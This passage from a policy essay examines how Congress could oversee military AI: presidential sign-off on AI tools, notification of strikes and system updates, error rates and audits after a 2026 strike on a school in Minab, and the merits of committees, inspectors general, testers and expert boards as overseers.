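Besides establishing who is responsible, requiring the president's signature would bring other agencies into the decision. Several administrations have used an interagency group of lawyers to review draft findings, and Deeks expects a similar process to develop for determinations. In a 2025 interview on the Lawfare podcast, she predicted that AI would shift power toward the Pentagon and the CIA and away from departments such as State and Justice, though she said she had no direct evidence. If she is right, the review would restore some of those departments' influence.

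Deeks would accept cabinet-level signatures if Congress and the executive thought requiring the president's was too burdensome. Gillibrand's S. 4656 would go lower and accept an under secretary's. But a defense secretary runs the department that wants to use the tool. A commander may know best whether a tool suits a particular mission, but is poorly placed to judge how an ally would react if the tool's use leaked. Congress could require the president's signature for tools that can kill or start a conflict without a person approving the action, and let the secretary sign for the rest.

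Congress can more easily insist on advance notice for a tool than for an operation. A hostage rescue may have to start within hours, but the Pentagon usually has to buy and test software before it can use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for stepping in even earlier, by requiring AI systems to meet standards for oversight, robustness and explainability before the military awards a contract. A standard document would list each system's known failure modes and describe its training data. The paper's reason for acting this early is that "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed" once the military fields a system.

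That is a good argument for technical certification at the time of purchase, but a weaker one for a presidential signature then, because the president would not yet have results from realistic tests of the finished system. The president should probably make the determination after those tests and before the system is first used in an operation.

The Coons-Reed bill falls between requiring notice and requiring approval. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that the bill would exempt some continuously supervised weapons from review if the defense secretary found them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. The secretary would have to notify Congress, and the exemption would apply only if Congress did not object. This gives legislators more power than notice alone, but silence would count as consent even if the committee had never read the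 notice.

### Five test cases

Deeks's trigger would reach some systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

| System | Does Deeks's trigger cover it? | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic missile defense | Probably, if it counts as AI | Exempt from senior review if supervised |
| Target-recommendation software | Probably, but open to dispute | Not covered |
| An autonomous cyber tool | Yes, if it can attack foreign networks | Exempt |
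| A language model that summarizes intelligence | Usually not | Not covered |
| A major update to an approved model | Only if the tool's use changes significantly | Applies only to weapon systems; new tests if machine learning changes how one operates |

**A ship's missile defense** uses force on its own, so it matches one of Deeks's examples. Some older systems follow fixed rules and may or may not count, depending on how the statute defines AI. The president would approve the system long before a missile arrived, so a determination would not delay firing. But it would take up the president's attention for a defense that few people object to. As DefenseScoop (2023) reported, the directive already exempts supervised systems that defend crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks. Congress could copy this exemption and limit it to systems that fire only on objects such as missiles and drones.

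Target-recommendation software does not fire anything, so it falls outside the example about tools that use force by themselves. It should still meet the general test, because a bad recommendation can get people killed. In early testing, according to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Pentagon lawyers could reply that the person who approves the strike creates the risk. Deeks's list needlessly strengthens this argument by including tools that lead directly to detention but not tools that lead directly to a strike.

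Congress should therefore name target recommendation in the statute. It would also have to decide where recommendation begins in the targeting process. Using AI to sort satellite images probably adds little risk if an analyst then checks the results, but software that nominates or ranks targets is much closer to the decision to kill.

An autonomous cyber tool that can attack foreign networks is the clearest case for requiring a determination. Deeks used such tools as a case study in her book, partly because she expected the military to adopt them early. On the podcast, she compared the danger to a "flash crash," the sudden market collapse that automated trading can cause. The tool might not kill anyone directly but could start a conflict that does. Requiring a determination would subject such a tool to senior review, which the directive does not require.

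The wording still has a gap, because the foreign-relations test concerns damage from an unauthorized disclosure. If the government openly acknowledged the tool, little would be left to disclose, but the tool could still malfunction and provoke another country. Congress could fix this by also covering serious damage from a tool's use or failure.

**A language model that summarizes intelligence** would usually need no determination, since it neither uses force nor chooses targets. If it summarized messages intercepted from an ally, a leak could be very damaging, but mostly because it would reveal the spying. This changes when the summaries go to people who select targets. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn court filing that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven during the war with Iran. The same model might need a determination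 for that work but not for summarizing news reports.

A bad summary can also do harm more slowly, by misleading officials about another country's plans. Patel notes that legislators may not know whether intelligence officials used AI to produce an important report. Requiring intelligence reports to disclose any significant use of AI would be a better and simpler solution than asking the president to approve every summarizing tool.

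Deeks's draft is weakest on major updates to a model. It would require the president to report significant changes in a tool's *use*. A new version of a model may do the same job as the old one but make different mistakes, and the Pentagon could say that the tool's use had not changed. Congress had the same trouble with covert action when the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbors under an existing program.

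Maven shows how much a system can change. The military had used it in targeting by 2019, when it helped in the operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. A determination signed in 2019 could hardly have described Grok's role in 2026.

The Senate committee's 1986 agreement with the CIA offers a precedent for fixing this. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required notice of first deliveries of military equipment even if they needed no new presidential approval. Congress could similarly list the AI changes that require notice, such as replacing the underlying model or adding a new kind of target. It could require a new signature only when an update let the system act with less human approval. O'Keefe would allow routine changes in advance, including security fixes and better user interfaces, which would reduce paperwork.

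### Objections and replies

Presidents have no special ability to judge technical tools, and their advisers may not be much better. The staff of an AI commission created by Congress, quoted in the Miller Center excerpt from Deeks's book, interviewed officials at various levels who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts." Deeks adds that officials may feel pressure to approve tools in order to win a race with other countries. If only a few people can assess a system, they may also fall into groupthink.

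She replies that the president would act on recommendations from several agencies and their lawyers, as with covert action. This process works fairly well for political and legal risks. A president does not need to understand a neural network to decide whether a cyber tool is worth the risk of a crisis with China. It works less well for reliability, because the White House may not notice if the Pentagon's error rates are wrong.

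On the podcast, Deeks accepted that Congress could probably reach the inner black box only indirectly. Officials who expect legislators to ask why a system chose a target have a reason to buy systems that give explanations, although she warned that a system may make up its explanation. Congress could also cut off funding for a tool until it became more accurate. Attaching test results to each determination would help. The standard assessment framework that Basumallik and colleagues describe could eventually provide a common format.

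The Pentagon's leaders would object that the process slows fielding. Hegseth's AI strategy calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war." Lawfare reports that the strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board to deal with anything that slows AI down, and the board would probably want to remove a requirement for a presidential determination. But the president would approve each tool once, not every time troops used it. The U.S. Code already lets a president approve an urgent covert action before the finding is in writing, and Congress could allow the same for AI. The delay would then depend mostly on how many tools needed a signature, which is another reason to exempt missile defenses and routine updates.

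Deeks conceded that Congress might choose not to act if China were leaping ahead. She also suggested that careful testing could be an advantage, since American troops do not want weapons that might attack them and foreign buyers may prefer systems they can trust. She wondered whether this was too optimistic, and it may be, at least for buyers who care more about price or speed.

The more serious danger is that agencies will avoid the requirement by defining their systems as outside it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review the Pentagon set up in 2012. In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had done so since. There may have been no qualifying weapons, or the reviews may have been secret. Human Rights Watch also asked who decides whether a weapon needs review, and Deeks's article does not answer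 that question for AI tools.

To discourage officials from using a strained definition to avoid the requirement, Congress could require a list of systems. An October 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to compile yearly inventories of national security AI with a high impact on rights and safety, according to Patel. If the committees received a similar list, with a reason for each system that had no determination, they could challenge doubtful reasons. O'Keefe would go further and make it a crime for employees to willfully deploy a system without the required approval. The threat of prosecution would make officials less willing to rely on a strained definition.

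A president might instead comply by signing a single, overly broad determination. Deeks asks for only a brief description of the tool, which leaves room for vague language. Patel notes that notification laws assume separate, identifiable actions, but an AI system that supports battlefield command may run all day in the background. A determination for such a system would cover many decisions the president never considered.

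Limits in the statute would help, such as requiring each determination to name the missions and types of target it covers and to expire after a year or two. O'Keefe also suggests that an approval could become void if an agency dropped one of the required safeguards. The defense committees could also refuse money until the president rewrote a vague determination, as the Senate intelligence committee did over Nicaragua in 1983. This would work better on a tool that needed new funding than on one the Pentagon had already bought.

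Finally, a president could argue that the requirement intrudes on the powers of the commander in chief. This objection is stronger here than for covert action, because choosing weapons during a war is so closely tied to a commander's job. But a determination would leave the choice with the president, and Congress would have no right to veto it. O'Keefe's proposal intrudes more, since Congress would have to approve each deployment by law. Even so, O'Keefe points out that early Congresses decided exactly how many troops the country had and what rations they received. A requirement to sign and report seems modest by comparison, particularly with an exception for emergencies. Presidents might still refuse to follow it in a crisis, as they have reserved the right to do with other notice laws.

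In an essay for Just Security, Deeks recommends that Congress at least require reports on national security AI if it cannot agree on determinations. She also wants the executive branch to create an interagency review of high-risk tools, whatever Congress does. Presidents Obama and Biden set up such reviews for targeted killings and, reportedly, for offensive cyber operations. A president could do the same for AI without waiting for a law, but the next president could abolish it just as easily. According to Handrinos, Deeks predicted in her March 2026 lecture that Congress would keep taking small steps on AI oversight unless a major crisis forced a larger change.

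## Can notification keep up with the speed, scale and opacity of AI?

A covert action is usually a separate project with its own purpose and budget, so a committee can follow it from the finding to the last payment. Military AI is harder to follow because it is spread through ordinary work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, uses AI so routinely that it created a standard label for intelligence products made with it, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). "We want to use it for everything, not just targeting," said Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the agency's director. The software also changes with each update, and private companies supply much of it. The war with Iran gives some idea of how notification would work under these conditions.

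### AI in the war with Iran

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how commanders used the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can request a list of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. The software identifies the unit best placed to attack each one and suggests a plan and munitions. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Democracy Now! quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, as saying that people always make the final decision to shoot, but that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds.

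The most specific public claim about AI's role comes from the sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Common Dreams quotes him as writing that the government version of Grok, working within Maven, "enabled US forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes.

Stanley's claim may exaggerate Grok's part. He wrote the declaration for a lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused the NAACP, a civil rights group, of trying to shut off the power supply for AI that supports the military (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The government had a reason to stress Grok's importance. His figure also matches the military's total for all American targets in the first four days (Airwars, *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign*, 2026), so he may have credited Grok with every one of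 them. "Enabled" could mean anything from choosing targets to summarizing reports. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model," apparently Anthropic's Claude (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A legislator who read both statements could not tell which model had done what.

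The overall pace of the strikes is clearer. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and later settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures in Aaj News' *US and Israel sustain air campaign on Iran after three weeks*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Just Security reports that Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, counted 17,000 in 40 days, but this figure includes Israeli strikes. These figures don't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work at once and planners must have chosen the first targets before the war began.

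### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on unnamed officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much trust in Maven.

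US databases listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although new walls had apparently separated the school from the neighboring base by 2017. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Military staff fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why.

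Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, officials had told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. These accounts may all be partly right. People failed to correct a record, the software ranked the records it had, and other people may have trusted the ranking too much.

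The public does not know whether a language model processed the Minab record, or whether Maven's recommendation changed the decision to strike. Analysts working by hand from the same database might have made the same mistake. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, which would put more of the blame on those commanders. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had done it.

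Congress has had trouble learning more. Over 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what part Maven had played, and as of September 20 the Pentagon had not answered publicly. According to a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), legislators had not received an investigation reportedly submitted in April. KEYT reported that Central Command, which ran the war, had kept it. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

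### How many notices?

Congress could require a notice for each strike, each operation or each AI system. The numbers below are rough.

| One notice for each | Notices from the war with Iran | What a committee could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | More than 13,000 in 38 days, counting each target as a strike | Look up a strike it already had doubts about |
| Operation | One in March, and another when strikes resumed in July | Question the conduct of the campaign as a whole |
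| AI system | For Maven, perhaps five since 2019, counting major changes | Study the tests and ask for changes |

If a committee aide spent 15 minutes on each strike notice, reading 13,000 of them would take 3,250 hours, or 11 aides working eight hours a day for all 38 days. The first day's notices would take 31 aides a full day to read. If notices were due within 48 hours, as in existing laws on military operations, American forces could hit more than a thousand other targets before the first notice was due.

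Even reading every notice might not have helped. Officials would probably have described the Minab strike as two missiles fired at a Revolutionary Guard facility, because the error was in the database they would have used to write the notice. An aide could have found the school on Google Maps, but only by checking that one site among a thousand.

The Pentagon may also be unable to say which strikes involved AI. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped find targets for a wave of strikes the same night. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described. Without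 better records, a notice could not reliably state whether AI was used in a strike.

A notice for each operation would be easy to read but would normally cover too much. It could still be useful if Congress specified the contents, including which AI tools the command planned to use and how many people would check their output. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. A committee that knew about the staff cut in advance could have asked how one person would help check a thousand targets a day.

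Notices about Maven itself might have covered its first use in targeting, the addition of Claude in late 2024, the arrival of Grok, the switch to newer OpenAI models and the changes after Minab. A committee has time to study five notices closely, even with long annexes of test results, but the notices would not show how troops used the system on a particular day.

Incident reports could fill much of that gap. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (Airwars, 2026) identified at least 130 separate incidents involving civilians between February 28 and March 23. That is five or six a day for American and Israeli strikes together, which a small staff could follow. The duty to report should depend on the harm, not on whether AI caused it, because establishing the cause may take months. Some American personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, so the Pentagon could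 have sent a first report within days.

The wording of the trigger could determine whether an event like Minab gets reported. The drafts of this year's defense law would have the Pentagon collect reports of AI failures, but Just Security notes that few of the bills specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on AI. Maven may have worked as its designers intended at Minab, so what happened there might not have qualified as an AI failure.

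Notification rules should cover near misses too. Torpey describes a chatbot that falsely told a special operations analyst that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American forces reportedly came close to boarding the ship. They fired nothing, so a law that required notice of each strike would not have covered the incident.

### What can a committee learn about an opaque system?

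A committee cannot expect a full explanation of why a language model ranked one target above another, and any reasons the model generates may be made up, as Deeks warned. But the committee can find out how often the system is wrong and whether people catch its mistakes.

A committee would naturally start with error rates, but an average can be misleading. Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly, according to Airwars, so the committee would need results for the places where the military expects to fight. It would also need to multiply the error rate by the number of targets. With 13,000 targets, a one percent error rate would mean the military had struck 130 wrong ones.

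Senator Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its ban on autonomous weapons only if a system made errors no more often than a trained operator. That standard is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't account for scale. Just Security reports that the first day's 1,000 targets were ten times as many as the military could process before Maven. A system with the same error rate as people but ten times their output would make ten times as many mistakes.

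Testing each program separately can also miss problems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes military targeting as a chain of algorithms whose flaws feed into one another. If four programs in a row were each right 95 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 81 percent of the time. Later steps might catch some errors or make others worse, so the Pentagon should test the whole chain.

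Tests of military AI should include the people who use it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current model tests reveal little about how people use AI under time pressure in a military hierarchy. Recognizing tanks correctly would not have prevented the Minab strike. A more relevant test would put outdated records into a practice target list and count how many the team caught while working at wartime speed. Schiff's bill comes fairly close to this by requiring tests with a realistic civilian presence and assessments of how people and machines work together.

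A committee can then use logs to check whether troops use the system as they did in the test. An Israeli intelligence source said of Lavender, an AI tool that Israel used to identify targets in Gaza, that they spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human." A committee could discover reviews this short from approval times alone, without knowing how Lavender works. Rejection rates are harder to interpret. If officers accept 99 percent of recommendations, the software may be very good or the officers may be inattentive.

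Sampled audits could help tell which. Auditors could pick 300 of the 13,000 targets at random, about eight for each day of the campaign, and ask analysts who had not seen Maven's recommendations to judge them from the original evidence. If one percent of the targets were wrong, the sample would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. The analysts would also need newer images and outside sources, or they might repeat the database's mistakes. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI* describes the military's own data on civilian harm as fragmented and largely absent from its investigations.

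A random sample would have had only about a 2 percent chance of including the disaster at Minab, so audits cannot replace incident reports. Auditors could improve the odds by sampling more heavily from targets that have old records or are near schools or hospitals.

### Which updates should Congress hear about?

Michael said in September 2026 that the Pentagon had moved all of Maven's work off Anthropic's models "months ago." He said that troops liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them." Neither preference nor speed shows whether the new models make fewer mistakes. Because of the switch, when legislators finally read the Minab investigation, they will be reading about a version of Maven that the military no longer uses.

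Michael said that the leading models change every month, perhaps every week. The committees would soon stop reading if the Pentagon reported every update, but reporting only new products would leave them unaware when a new model took over Maven's work.

Congress could instead set thresholds for when a change is material enough to report. A new underlying model should always count. For smaller updates, the Pentagon could rerun a fixed set of tests and notify the committees if the error rate rose by more than a set amount for any type of target. It should also report when software takes over a step that a person used to do, or when the time people spend checking each target falls sharply. Security patches that had none of these effects could go into a quarterly list. The committees would need to see how the Pentagon designed the tests, since easy ones would rarely trigger a notice.

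Even a safety improvement can be a material change. After Minab, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which have reportedly caught some anomalies. Central Command also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These checks are probably worth having, but some users relied on Maven to catch stale records even before the new features, and they may now check less themselves. A committee should ask how many bad records the new features miss.

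### Approval before the fighting starts

Commanders could reasonably object that modern war is too fast for Congress, or even the president, to review individual strikes. But faster operations make it more valuable to approve systems in advance, because there is less time to correct a bad system once troops are using it.

Whitworth said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody can exercise much judgment at that rate, so officials have to exercise it earlier, when they decide what data the software can use, what kinds of target it can recommend and how many people must check the results. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes between AI "supporting the kill chain" and "controlling" it (Task & Purpose). That distinction is hard to maintain if people approve recommendations faster than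 they can assess them. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The delay from advance review also looks smaller when one system supports thousands of strikes. The 15 days' notice in Gillibrand's bill, spread over 13,000 targets, comes to less than two minutes per target, and none of it would fall during combat. But a flaw that reviewers missed could recur across many strikes.

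Approval in advance works only if the military later uses the system roughly as tested. The approval should therefore include a limit on pace. None of the bills that Just Security reviewed contains one. Suppose the tests gave people ten minutes to check each target. At that rate, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take about 167 hours, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A command with only ten people would have to add staff, strike fewer targets or tell the committees that it was exceeding the approved pace. Just Security warns that the military tends to resist limits on the speed or scale of its operations, so Congress would probably have to allow exceptions for emergencies. A command that used an exception could send the committees its checking times and error reports within 48 hours, while there was still time to slow down.

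## Who should do the overseeing?

Reports on error rates and checking times help only if the people who receive them can understand and act on them. Gillibrand's bill would send its notices to the armed services committees, which already receive most of the Pentagon's reports. Congress could instead choose the intelligence committees, a new AI committee, or a body of experts that reports to Congress.

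| | Armed services committees | Intelligence committees | New select or joint committee | Expert body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Most Pentagon reports, but little about the CIA | Intelligence programs, but few notices of military operations | Whatever Congress gives it | Could include data and models |
| Expertise | Weapons and budgets | Secret programs | Could hire engineers from the start | Potentially the best |
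| Control of money | Authorize defense spending | Authorize intelligence spending | Probably none | None |
| Independence from the Pentagon | Weakened by interest in bases and contracts | Somewhat better | Good at first | Good if the president cannot fire its members |
| Party incentives | Strong | Strong, though the Senate committee is almost evenly split | Depend on its membership | Weaker, but presidents may choose the members |

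### Armed services or intelligence?

The armed services committees have the strongest claim to this role because they write the NDAA, which passes almost every year. If the Pentagon ignores a reporting duty, they can attach a penalty to the next bill, as Congress did with Hegseth's travel budget. The law on the armed forces also contains more than 300 requirements for reports to Congress, according to Hathaway and colleagues. But a congressional aide told the researchers that some observers consider these committees friendlier to the military and less willing to oversee it rigorously.

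The intelligence committees have more practice with secret programs, though their record is mixed, and they have less control over the money for military AI. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2018 that the House intelligence committee helps authorize the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that supports the armed forces. The Senate intelligence committee can only make informal recommendations about it to the Senate Armed Services Committee. If senators on the intelligence committee found a flaw in a targeting system, they would probably have to persuade another committee to fix it.

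Party loyalty affects both pairs of committees. Legislators often protect a president of their own party even when this weakens Congress. Democrats will take over the chairs in January, which will give the committees more reason to investigate Trump's Pentagon and Republicans more reason to dismiss the committees' findings.

### Reports that stay in one committee

Another problem with giving one committee the job is that other committees may not get the information. Since 2013 Congress has required more and better reports on drone strikes, special operations and cyberattacks. Hathaway and colleagues found that these laws also confined the information to separate committees, an effect they call siloing. They list eight required reports on military cyber operations. All eight go to the armed services committees, but only one also goes to the intelligence and foreign relations committees, and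 it mainly describes attacks by other countries.

After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassim Soleimani in January 2020, the Senate's armed services and foreign relations committees both debated how to respond. Senator Tim Kaine, who sat on both, had learned in armed services briefings about American cyber operations against Iran, but he could not tell his colleagues on the foreign relations committee about them. In 2014 that committee supported a plan to train and equip Syrian rebels, though its chair and senior minority member did not know the details of a similar CIA program that had begun the year before.

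Classification rules cause much of this. The agency that produces a secret normally decides who needs to know it, and a committee seat does not guarantee access. One former aide had relevant information from an earlier committee job, but he could not share it with the legislator he later worked for, or even say that it existed.

Committees also guard their jurisdictions. Daniel Rosenthal, a former White House counterterrorism official, wrote that they lobby the executive branch to withhold information from other committees. Agencies can exploit this rivalry. Another former aide recalled that when the CIA and the Pentagon were running competing operations in one country, members of Congress called the White House on behalf of the agency they were supposed to oversee.

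Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews. Several examples come from one former lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which had lost influence under the new laws, so he had reason to resent the arrangement. But anyone can check the statutes to see who receives reports, and they show the same pattern. The article's suggestion that better-shared information might have prevented the deaths in Niger is much weaker, because the article offers no evidence that a well-informed committee would have changed the mission.

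### Would an AI committee help?

In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, proposed a select committee on cybersecurity in each chamber. Hathaway and colleagues object that these committees would bring cyber information together but isolate it from the committees responsible for everything cyber operations affect. The proposal would also be hard to pass. When Senator John McCain proposed a similar committee in 2011, almost every committee leader refused to give up jurisdiction.

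An AI committee would probably repeat this mistake on a larger scale, because the military uses AI in many kinds of work. If only the new committee received Maven's test results, the armed services committees would authorize money for the system without seeing those results. The new committee might understand the software without knowing how the war was going.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the closest precedent for a committee built around one technology. It had equal numbers of members from each chamber and developed expertise. Unlike any other joint committee, it could send bills directly to the House and Senate floors, according to the Congressional Research Service. But an AI committee might face the same conflict between shaping policy and overseeing it as the Joint Committee did, particularly if its members believed the country was in a race with China.

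Merging the existing committees would be harder still. More than a quarter of all senators sat on the Armed Services Committee in 2021, so a merged committee would either be very large or have to drop many current members.

Hathaway and colleagues prefer four smaller changes:

- The armed services, intelligence and foreign relations committees would share more members. Their chairs and senior minority members would also sit on one another's committees without a vote.
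- Agencies would brief several committees together when an operation crossed their boundaries.
- Members could share classified information with colleagues who needed it to legislate.
- Committee leaders and their staff would meet regularly in a congressional version of the National Security Council.

Joint briefings seem the most useful of these for AI. A former aide recalled that a joint briefing after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden let members follow the operation from the first intelligence to the targeting and the raid itself. A similar session on the Minab school could cover the outdated database entry, Maven's recommendation and the decision to fire. If each committee heard only from the agency it oversees, each might conclude that the mistake happened somewhere else.

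The rule on sharing secrets would help members in Kaine's position, but agencies might respond by telling every committee less. A congressional security council would take no jurisdiction from existing committees, so they would have less reason to fight it. Chairs have little spare time, though, so a staff group is more likely to meet. One of the aides warned that even a staff group would need extra money.

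A temporary select committee is easier to defend. One with a deadline and a single subject, such as AI targeting in the war with Iran, could investigate as the Church Committee did and then hand its files to the permanent committees.

### Inspectors general

A statutory inspector general audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The CIA's inspector general must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of significant problems. In 2010 Congress created similar posts at the National Security Agency and three other Pentagon intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that inspectors general's reports have lightened the committees' workload.

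Inspectors general could be very useful for overseeing AI because they already have investigators with security clearances inside the department. They could compare a system's logs with what officers told Congress, much as the CIA's inspector general checked the agency's story about searching Senate files. But the defense secretary has an unusual power to block Pentagon investigations that require access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if he decides national security requires it. A wartime review of targeting software could easily require such access, though Congress must receive a report if he uses the power.

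On January 24, 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge ruled that the firings were illegal but declined to reinstate the officials. *The Anti-Corruption Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026) describes such losses as part of a wider erosion or dismantling of oversight within the executive branch.

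The Pentagon office kept working under an acting inspector general. At the request of Wicker and Reed, it investigated Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to share details of planned strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement instead. In December 2025 the office concluded that he had violated Pentagon policy. It could still embarrass a secretary, but its next leader will know that a president fired Storch and that the court did not reinstate him.

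### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because many members did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works.

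One of the office's first cases was the Sergeant York, an Army antiaircraft gun that used radar and a computer to track its targets. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it when realistic tests in 1985 showed that it performed poorly, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it. Congress would want the same kind of test for an autonomous drone, ideally before the Pentagon has spent that much.

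In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Arms Control Association reported that the office's budget would also be cut by two-thirds under a proposal for fiscal 2027. Fewer testers might be able to check a few major weapons, but they could hardly keep up with software whose underlying model changes every few months.

### Judges and technical reviewers

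Inspectors general and testers can warn about a system but cannot forbid its use. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can forbid some kinds of surveillance. Its 11 judges, whom the chief justice selects from the federal district courts, hear most requests in secret with only the government present.

After the court learned about the telephone-record violations in 2009, Judge Reggie Walton ordered the National Security Agency to get the court's approval for each search of the records, except to deal with an imminent threat to life. The restriction lasted about six months, while the agency worked on the problems. No congressional committee could have imposed it so quickly. Until then, however, the court had relied on the agency's own descriptions, and nobody in the courtroom had the job of challenging them. In 2015 Congress told the court to appoint outside advisers, including some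 with technical expertise, for important new questions.

Judges would be poorly placed to approve military targets, and presidents would call their involvement an intrusion on the commander in chief's powers. A more realistic model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's role under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Each year, the court reviews the rules for choosing surveillance targets but leaves individual choices to the agencies. Similarly, a reviewer of military AI could approve a system's permitted uses and minimum human checks.

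The Netherlands has put technical expertise closer to the decision. Since 2018 its intelligence services have needed approval from a three-member committee, the TIB, before hacking a computer or tapping a communications cable. The responsible minister approves the request first, then the committee decides whether it is lawful, and a rejection is binding. At least two members must have experience as judges, and the third has been a technical expert. The rule also covers the military intelligence service, but it does not apply to weapons.

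The services complained that this procedure was too slow for cyber operations, because hackers can switch servers before a new approval arrives. In 2022 Bert Hubert, the committee's technical member, resigned over the government's plan to loosen the rules. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some control over operations against hostile states' hackers to a second body, the CTIVD, which supervises operations while they run and can order them to stop. The government can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

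Hubert's resignation suggests that the change had a real drawback, but combining approval with later monitoring suits software that keeps changing. Experts could approve a targeting system once, then monitor its updates and error rates and suspend it if it became too different from what they had approved. American law would make it hard to give that power to anyone outside the president's control, so Congress would probably have to settle for experts who only give advice.

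### A privacy board for AI

The United States already has such an advisory body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviewed the telephone program in 2014.

Patel, who reviewed Deeks's book, argues for using the board as a model. Her Just Security article *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, proposes that Congress expand the board or create a new one to review all AI in national security systems. The board would follow each system from the decision to adopt it through later changes in how agencies used it. If the risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties were too great, it could recommend that the agency stop.

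Each agency would have to name an official to tell the board about every existing or proposed system. The board could examine training data, test results and the models themselves. It would also have to seek declassification of its reports. The existing board drew criticism, including from one of its own members, for not seeking to declassify its report on XKeyscore, a National Security Agency surveillance program.

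The proposal also corrects weaknesses in the original board. At the end of 2023 the board had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. Its budget was $12.3 million, while the Justice Department's inspector general had $149 million. All its members except the chair worked part time, and only one had ever served a full six-year term. Vacancies often left it without a quorum. Patel wants full-time members, some with expertise in machine learning, and salaries that can attract engineers.

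For military AI, though, the mandate has a large gap. The existing board can review military counterterrorism programs but has mostly studied effects on people in the United States. Patel's test for stopping a system covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but not the civilians a strike might kill abroad or the risk of starting a war. Congress would have to add both, or the board could spend years on airport screening and never review Maven.

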